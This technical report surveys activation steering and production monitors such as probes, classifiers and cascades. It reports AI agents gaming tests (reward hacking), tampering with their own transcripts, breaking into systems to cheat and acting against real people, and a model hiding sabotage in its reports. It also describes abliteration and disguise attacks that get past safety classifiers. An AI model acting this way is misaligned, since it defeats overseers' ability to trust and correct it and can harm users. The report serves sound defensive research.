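Steering takes few examples, but producing them can take a lot of compute. Fifty scenarios were enough to build an honesty vector, and a language model can write the answers in minutes. Meek and colleagues needed agent runs that took about three hours each on a high-end GPU, or roughly 300 GPU-hours for all 103 transcripts. They also used another language model to label the sentences. Once the examples are ready, calculating the difference in means is trivial.

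Applying the vector takes very little compute. The classifier that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use takes 2*d* + 2 operations per token at each steered layer, where *d* is the number of activations per token. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, that is about 8,200 operations, compared with hundreds of millions for the layer itself.

The strictest requirement is access to the software that runs the model. A company that uses a closed model through an API cannot read or change the model's activations. If the clinic rents its chatbot this way, it would have to ask the provider to do the steering. Russinovich's method also requires software that marks where each tool's output begins and ends.

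The behaviour must also have a usable direction at some layer. If a classifier performs poorly on new examples, that layer probably doesn't represent the behaviour in a way that steering can use, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest weakening or skipping steering there. Good performance on the training examples is weak evidence of a usable direction, because with 100 examples and 4,096 numbers for each, a classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance. A good direction also needs the right strength, which depends on the model, the layer and the task. Steering too strongly can garble the text or alter other behaviours.

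### Steering in public products

Users cannot easily tell whether a developer steers the model they are talking to. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public chat with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model openly steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but this was a demonstration rather than a safety measure. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, three of whom worked at Anthropic, still described using capping in production as an open challenge. GovAI's list of safeguards also leaves out steering. Both suggest that steering against harmful behaviour was still mainly a research method, although a developer could be using it without saying so.

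Steering has a clearer use in tests before release. AuditBench is a set of models that researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator using the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues found the hidden behaviour about 80–90% of the time in two groups of these models, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. Some damage to the model's other abilities matters less here because users don't see the steered answers.

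People also use the underlying idea to remove safeguards. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names. This means someone has removed the direction for refusal, so the model complies with almost any request. Some of these models have millions of downloads.

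## What else steering changes

The vector that Meek and colleagues built to stop a coding agent from cheating also changed how often characters lied in the model's short stories. This is not very surprising, since cheating and lying are related, but other side effects are harder to foresee. For example, steering a model to answer in a particular data format can make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

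### Overlapping directions

Suppose *v* is the clinic chatbot's direction for bad dosing advice and *w* is its direction for refusing dangerous requests, both of length 1. Adding *s* times *v* to the activations *h* also changes the projection on *w*:

$$w \cdot (h + s\,v) - w \cdot h = s\,(w \cdot v)$$

The dot product *w*·*v* measures how much the two directions overlap. In the two-number model from the previous section, the bad advice direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the refusal direction is *w* = (1, 0). Then *w*·*v* = 0.6, so steering with *s* = −3 lowers the projection on bad advice by 3 and the projection on refusal by 1.8. If the chatbot refuses only when the refusal projection is high enough, it may now answer a question about lethal doses that it used to refuse. Steering along *v* doesn't change the projection on a direction at right angles to it, such as (0.8, −0.6), because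 their dot product is zero.

A model with 4,096 activations per token can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, think this overlap is the simplest explanation for the side effects they measured, but they present it as a hypothesis.

The dot product also describes only the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers compute from the altered activations, and they can amplify a side effect, cancel it or reverse it.

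### Forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how well overlap predicts side effects in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and detecting harmful intent. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model. The resulting table has a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour, and each entry is the change in score between the lowest and highest strengths.

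Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. These vectors had an average of 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects each. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest, on the smallest model, exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

A single pattern, ranging from taking initiative and explaining at length to being terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. Much of what steering changes may therefore be style. But about half of the significant effects remained when the researchers removed this pattern. The effects on safety behaviours also differed considerably between model families, so a vector that doesn't affect refusals in one model may affect them in another.

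The dot product of two directions is the same in either order, but the measured effects often depended on which direction was used for steering. In 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict both results, and the best one tested explained at most 23% of the variation. Overlap with the refusal direction, a common safety check, poorly predicted the effect on refusals, so a small dot product with that direction is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

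Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text they trained a matrix *W*, which estimates how activations at the steered layer carry over to a layer four or five further on. They also trained a probe *r* for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast effect of vector *i* on behaviour *j* is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

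Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate at ranking all the side effects of a new vector. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for the plain dot product and 0.83–0.91 for repeating the measurement. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes could not recognise well.

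The researchers call side effects "largely predictable", which seems overstated. The forecast gets the direction wrong in at least a fifth of its strongest predictions, and it doesn't estimate the size of an effect. But it needs fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers, so it is an easy way to decide what to test first.

### Results across methods

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on three small models, using 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. They steered the models to reduce hallucination and social bias, and also to stop refusing, as an attacker might. They measured side effects as the root-mean-square change on all the datasets outside the target area, which counts improvements as well as harm.

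Steering hardly changed reasoning, with side effects below 2% in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, and on moral and political judgement. These exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%.

The experiments on hallucination are the most relevant to a developer who steers against harm. Some shifted the models' political views, by up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Steering Llama not to contradict the text it had been given left it partly jailbroken, much more openly biased and worse at moral judgements, even with a method designed to limit side effects.

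Prompting is a useful point of comparison, because anyone can try it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the model express a given concept while answering ordinary questions. A judge scored how clearly the answer expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the question and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. These are some results for the smaller model, with each method at its best overall strength:

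| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (trained steering that adjusts its strength for each token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The researchers also averaged eleven measures of side effects on such things as knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt on either model without also having larger side effects. Methods that train the vector generally did better than those that calculate it from averages.

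Side effects also grew on unfamiliar inputs. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still produced the concept about as strongly as in English, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods. For difference in means, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

These results favour prompting, but expressing an arbitrary concept is easy for a model that follows instructions. Meek and colleagues also found that written rules worked about as well as steering, but one contrary sentence from the user undid most of the rules' benefit. None of the 15 measures in the suite covers that weakness.

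### Refusals and jailbreaks

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models along random directions and gave them harmful requests that the models had always refused. Compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. It averaged 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B across 1,000 random directions and 100 requests.

Directions with a known meaning were no safer. The researchers took 1,000 of them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features people can interpret, and the average for Llama was again 4.6%. The directions that stopped the most refusals represented harmless concepts such as brand identity. These directions had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, which agrees with Ong and colleagues' findings.

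Differences in method help explain why random directions did so little in one experiment but broke refusals in the other. Korznikov and colleagues used pushes that were large relative to the activations, and a few broken refusals in a hundred would barely change an average score over ordinary prompts.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) steered three older open models towards goals that a developer might well have, which is closer to practice than steering in random directions. One goal was to answer in JSON, a common data format. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The success rate of an automated jailbreak attack rose from 77% to 89%.

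The other goal was to reduce refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B these fell from 2% to 0%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally starts. If the model begins without refusing, it tends to continue answering.

A more carefully built vector can avoid the obvious damage and still make the model more vulnerable to attackers. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal in four models. They built the vectors partly from examples of the model rightly refusing harmful requests, or removed the vectors' overlap with the direction for such refusals. The table shows safety scores, where 100 means no harmful answers, and the range of changes across the five methods.

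| Model | Plain harmful requests | Change, in points | With a jailbreak added | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Models mostly stayed as safe on plain requests, but every method made every model less resistant to jailbreaks. For example, difference in means raised the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered on one test by 8 points and lowered its safety under jailbreaks by 28 points.

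Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations for an explanation and found that jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, produce activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with requests that look harmless therefore also makes it comply with jailbreaks.

The results above come from steering towards compliance, towards a format or in no particular direction. Steering towards a safer character can have the opposite effect. When Lu and colleagues kept models close to their normal assistant persona, jailbreaks succeeded less often.

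### Misalignment caused by steering

A steering vector can also carry misalignment from one model to another. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built such vectors in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments.
2. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding prompts, without answers, and record both sets of activations.
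3. Average the differences between them at each chosen layer.

They then added the resulting vector to the original model's activations. On one set of harmful requests, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of coherent harmful answers from 0% to 23%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 20%. On a second set, the rate rose from 0% to 35%, compared with 29% after fine-tuning. Five other models showed the same pattern, and vectors from bad medical, financial and sports advice also had an effect.

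These vectors came from models the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful data. Vectors from a model trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can reproduce the harm done by bad training data, but not that steering against a harmful behaviour creates misalignment. The result is a warning for developers who build vectors from a fine-tuned model without checking its training data.

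Both tests consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model complies. Betley and colleagues found that such compliance can occur without broad misalignment, so the term "emergent misalignment" may not fit what these tests measure.

### Damage that common benchmarks miss

Most evaluations of steering check whether the model can still write fluently and answer exam questions. These checks would have missed nearly all the safety problems above. Steering Llama in random directions strongly enough to break its refusals lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell significantly only with one method on one model.

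Benchmarks designed for steering can have the same gap. AxBench covers 500 steering targets, but its only measures of side effects are fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction. Testing with JailbreakBench's 100 plain harmful requests, without adding jailbreaks, will miss the loss of resistance shown in the table above. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Only two included checks for effects on behaviours closely related to the target, and none included tests of those behaviours under adversarial prompts.

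Even a score for the target behaviour can mislead. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones, and the aggregate scores concealed the difference. A low rate of harmful answers can also be the result of incoherent text. When Cao and colleagues increased the strength of their harmful vector, the rate of harmful answers rose to 37% and then fell back to 0%, by which point only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

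### Limiting the side effects

The two-direction example suggests an obvious remedy, which is to remove from *v* whatever it shares with the direction to be protected:

$$v' = v - (w \cdot v)\,w$$

One of the methods that Goyal and Daumé tested does this for over-refusal, with *w* as the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. It lowered resistance to jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points, 3 to 6 points less than difference in means did. It was also less effective than difference in means against over-refusal on the main test for three of the four models. Making the dot product zero protects *w* only at that layer, and only to the extent that *w* captures what the model uses to refuse.

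A developer can also add harmful prompts to the examples that define the vector. Xiong and colleagues report that this reduced the damage from steering towards compliance, both on plain requests and under attack, but they call their study preliminary.

Screening steering settings takes little compute and seems worthwhile. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering was often more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but side effects often more than doubled.

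**Conditional steering** applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen type of prompt. When Siu and colleagues used it instead of the filter to suppress refusals, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had very roughly half the side effects, close to the filtered level. It also worked well against hallucination on average, though it can still fail badly, as it did with the partly jailbroken Llama above. It did worse against bias, because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones and triggered the condition too often. Disguised harmful requests may cause similar errors, since their activations resemble those of harmless requests.

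In theory, capping should disturb unrelated text less than addition does, but how much less is uncertain. Lu and colleagues used capping to cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, but that figure is relative to no steering. Meek and colleagues found no clear difference between capping and addition in how well the model could still program. Neither result shows how capping affects the social and moral behaviours that changed most in the wider tests.

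**Minimising collateral change** means looking for the least disruptive way to achieve a given amount of steering. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scale the activations *h* to length 1 and look for new activations *x*, also of length 1, that solve

$$\min_x \; (x-h)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot x = \alpha$$

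Here *α* is the target projection on the steering direction, and the matrix *Σ* is the average of *hh*ᵀ over reference text. *Σ* penalises changes more along directions the model uses heavily than along those it rarely uses. The method then restores the activation's original length. It slows the model by 0.9–4%.

At the same steering success, Nguyen and colleagues' method gave up to 20% better accuracy on six ability benchmarks than simple addition. But it did little better than a simpler method that rotates the activations towards *v* and also keeps their length constant. On the model where it helped most, average steering success rose from 52.7% to 54.8% and accuracy from 60.1% to 60.4%. On another, steering success fell from 7.6% to 6.9%. Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length constant, which needs no matrix. Nguyen and colleagues tested the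 method only by removing refusals, and they measured side effects on ability benchmarks, where steering usually does the least damage.

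## Monitoring a model in production

Even a carefully built steering vector changes what the model computes, so it can alter behaviour it was not meant to affect. A monitor avoids this problem because it only reads from the model, but any dangerous answer it misses still reaches the user.

### A second model that reads the text

The most familiar kind of monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and scores how likely it is to break a written policy. Software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

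How well a monitor works depends largely on which text it reads. In 2025, Anthropic published a system called Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past both by scattering a request through innocent material, or by having the model answer in disguised terms. Neither the prompt nor the answer then looked harmful on its own.

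They replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers, testers paid to break the system, then looked for serious holes, defined as a single method of attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half the rate, but with only two holes found in the new design, the difference could easily be chance.

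Disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker, because the model has to work in an awkward form. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks is a reason for caution, since attackers may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### A probe that reads the activations

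A text monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running it, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe reuses the model's own activations instead. The simplest version, a linear probe, turns the activations *h*ₜ at token *t* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

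Training on labelled examples sets the direction *w* and the offset *b*. The dot product is the same projection that steering uses, but the probe only measures it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

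A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong. If one flag is enough to stop an answer, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 opportunities for a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average *z* over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose harmless text scores about −4 and one stray word scores 8. Judged alone, that word has a harm score of 99.97%. Averaged with 15 ordinary neighbours, it gives

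$$\bar z = \frac{8 + 15 \times (-4)}{16} = -3.25$$

which is a harm score of under 4%. A harmful passage in which every token scores 3 still averages 3, or about 95%. Averaging removes isolated spikes and keeps sustained evidence. In service, the researchers use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then has to remember only one number.

A second change deals with the labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open just like a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm, so a low score on a harmless-looking opening adds almost nothing to the training loss. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe with both changes did better than with either alone, and nearly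 as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Long inputs

The right amount of averaging depends on the length of the text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, many close to a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or between harmless code repositories.

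A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of these attacks, because the harmful tokens barely changed the average. If 300 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score −4, the average is about −3.995, compared with −4 without the attack. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88%.

The design that the researchers selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor:

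| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

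The probe in the second row makes the opposite error. It uses the highest score anywhere in a long text, so it finds the attack but also flags harmless passages that resemble one. It flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also solved the problem, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

The thresholds partly explain the high miss rates in the last two columns, because Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They acknowledge that none of their techniques did much against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also read only the user's input, so they don't check whether an answer turns harmful halfway through. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

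### Cascades

A cascade combines a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. The first checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so the second can be slow and thorough. The first monitor's threshold for flagging can be low, because a flag only sends the case to the second.

Suppose the first stage passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. If the second stage then flags 95% of the harmful cases it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the whole system has

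$$d = 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%, \qquad f = 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$$

Compared with the first stage alone, the false positive rate falls a hundredfold and the detection rate falls by five percentage points. But however good the second stage is, it cannot recover the 5% that the first stage discarded.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is very low or very high, the cascade uses the probe's classification. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to Gemini. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

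Anthropic's version sends everything the probe scores above one threshold to a text classifier, then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they did much better on recorded attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers helped less because their errors were more alike.

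Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Costs are relative to the first row, and the last column shows the share of real traffic each system would refuse.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious holes per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
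| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Part of this reduction came from newer classifier models and better software, which had already cut the text-only cascade's computation by a factor of 5.4 before probes were added. The version that Anthropic published in 2025 increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of traffic. The last design refused 0.05%, but the same type of system as the 2025 version refused only 0.073% in this comparison. If the old design still added 23% to computation, the last one would add somewhat under 1%.

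The 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. That figure includes any harmful requests, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no single attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At the old design's rate they would have found about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but not conclusive. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find attacks on the text-only cascade that met this standard for all eight questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

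### A probe for long agent sessions

Agents are harder to monitor than chats because an agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, of which only a few are harmful. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a small memory that it updates with every token, so each score can take earlier messages into account.

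The probe's training data also differ from Anthropic's. A language model divided each session into passages, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage separately. The researchers trained the probe on over a million of these labels. They compared it with text monitors, including the open model Kimi K3 with a written policy. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a validation set of harmless sessions.

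| Result on new sessions | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe scored 93.1% and the other monitor 72.7% on individual passages. At the same setting, the two were almost equally good at detecting whether a session contained anything harmful. The probe was better at locating the harmful passages, which matters for a system that has to intervene at the right moment, but much less for one that sends whole sessions to a reviewer. At the stricter setting, the probe was better at both tasks.

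The comparison also favours the probe in some ways. The probe was trained on data from the same sources as the test, while Kimi K3 is a general model that got one attempt at each passage. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, the text monitors were more accurate when few false alarms were allowed. A language model labelled the passages, and the test did not count those it could not settle, so the results cover the clearer cases. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from automated red-teaming but only 72.7% of those from deployment.

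The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded, and with it 0.56% succeeded without raising a flag. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so a program that could learn from its failures might evade the probe more often.

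With 64 users at once, Beam produced only 0.6% fewer tokens per second when the probe ran on its own GPU, separate from the four that ran the model. The extra GPU added 25% more hardware, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing therefore looks like the better choice for a developer with no GPU to spare, unless the extra delay is a problem.

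### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with good error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. If a share *π* of exchanges is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. With 93% detection and a 5% false positive rate, close to the Reflection AI probe's looser setting, the monitor raises 93 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to read some 540 flagged exchanges to find one that was harmful. At two minutes each, the whole pile would take almost 1,700 hours.

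At a false positive rate of 0.05%, there would be only about 500 false alarms. If detection stayed at 93%, one alarm in six would be real. But a higher threshold also misses more. The probe's detection of harmful sessions dropped from 94% to 80% between the 5% and 1% settings, and its detection of passages fell much further. Nobody has published its detection at 0.05%, so the last row of this table assumes 50%:

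| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 5% | 93 | 50,000 | 1 in 540 |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 10,000 | 1 in 126 |
| 50% (assumed) | 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 1 in 11 |

The best row to choose depends on what happens after an alarm. The first row suits a low-compute first stage that passes its alarms to another monitor. The last row is closer to what a service needs if an alarm blocks the user or goes straight to a person.

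The false positive rate also depends on who uses the service. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds using difficult harmless sessions, since legitimate security work resembles an attack. When they ran the probe at the 5% setting on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, it flagged only 0.56%. At that rate, a million harmless sessions would produce 5,600 false alarms instead of 50,000. A security company whose staff test networks all day could see a rate above 5%. Developers should measure the rate on their own traffic, which a shadow deployment makes fairly easy.

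False alarms matter much less when the harmful behaviour is common. In the clinic's first example, 12% of answers about missed doses were dangerous, and 108 of the monitor's 126 flags were correct. The pharmacist's problem there would be the number of correct flags, and fixing the chatbot would make more sense than continuing to catch its mistakes.

### What happens after an alarm

The same monitor can prevent harm or merely record it, depending on the response.

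| Response | What still gets through | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer or action | Missed cases, and anything sent or done before the alarm | The user loses a good answer |
| Pause for a closer check | The same, plus harmful cases that the checker approves | The user waits |
| Review later | Everything, at least the first time | A reviewer loses time |

**Blocking** works best when the alarm comes early. Alfano and colleagues compared the timing of the probe's first alarm and the first harmful passage in 2,828 harmful sessions. The alarm came before the passage in 10% of sessions, during it in 56% and after it in 28%, and there was no alarm in the other 6%. Blocking at the first alarm would have let the first harmful passage through in about a third of the sessions. But some of those passages are user requests, so a late alarm may still come before the model has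 helped.

Software can also hold back each token until its score has arrived, as Reflection AI's does. This keeps the user from reading text that the monitor is about to flag, but it adds to the delay. Holding back tokens doesn't help with harm that becomes clear only later. If an agent copies a customer database in step 10 and tries to send it to a stranger in step 40, blocking step 40 still prevents the leak. But if the agent deletes the database in step 10, it has to be blocked before the deletion.

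**Pausing** means the system stops before a risky action and asks a stronger monitor or a person. This suits agents, because a delay of a minute rarely matters in a task that takes hours. Users will tolerate more false alarms than with blocking, as long as the checker answers quickly. People can't check 50,000 false alarms quickly, so most pauses have to end with an automatic decision.

A developer can also pause a whole activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it stopped its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of them.

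**Later review** can't prevent the harm it finds, but unlike the other responses, it lets the reviewer read the entire session, compare sessions and use a model that would be too slow to run live. It is also the easiest way to learn which behaviour needs a permanent fix. However, it usually undercounts harmful behaviour. AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for cheating by models to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

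Large developers combine these responses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response. This is a longer cascade, and it has the same weakness if only the cases that the probes flag reach the later stages.

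### When the model itself misbehaves

The systems from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI are mainly meant to detect users with harmful aims. Detecting an agent that cheats on an ordinary programming task requires evidence from the agent's actions, reasoning or activations.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, tried monitoring activations. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. Those rates depend on a broad definition that includes runs in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a memorised solution. The stricter definition that Meek and colleagues used for coding agents would often not count such runs.

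The researchers built a direction for reward hacking from simple synthetic code examples, using the difference in means. To check what it represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither was about a coding agent, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure and not just a style of code. This is evidence of a signal that accompanies cheating, but it doesn't establish that a model "knows" it is cheating in the way a person would.

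Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacks that language models reading the reasoning had missed, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. It suggests using them to pause runs in progress and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating. Reward hacking is common enough here that the base rate is not an obstacle, and it matters more that probes take little compute. Goodfire mentions an investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read.

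Monitors for agents also need records that the agent can't alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how to cheat on a test. Goodfire notes that some of the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A developer who relies on later review should keep the logs where the agent can't access them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning sometimes gives a warning before any harm occurs, for example when an agent writes that it will edit the tests because it can't solve the task. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

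A model's reasoning can also reveal that its report to the user is misleading. AISI tested models on tasks where the earlier steps already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the runs in which Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. A monitor that read only the final report would have missed the problem in those runs. The figure was 5–8% for two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know the cause, and the models may have recognised that they were in a test.

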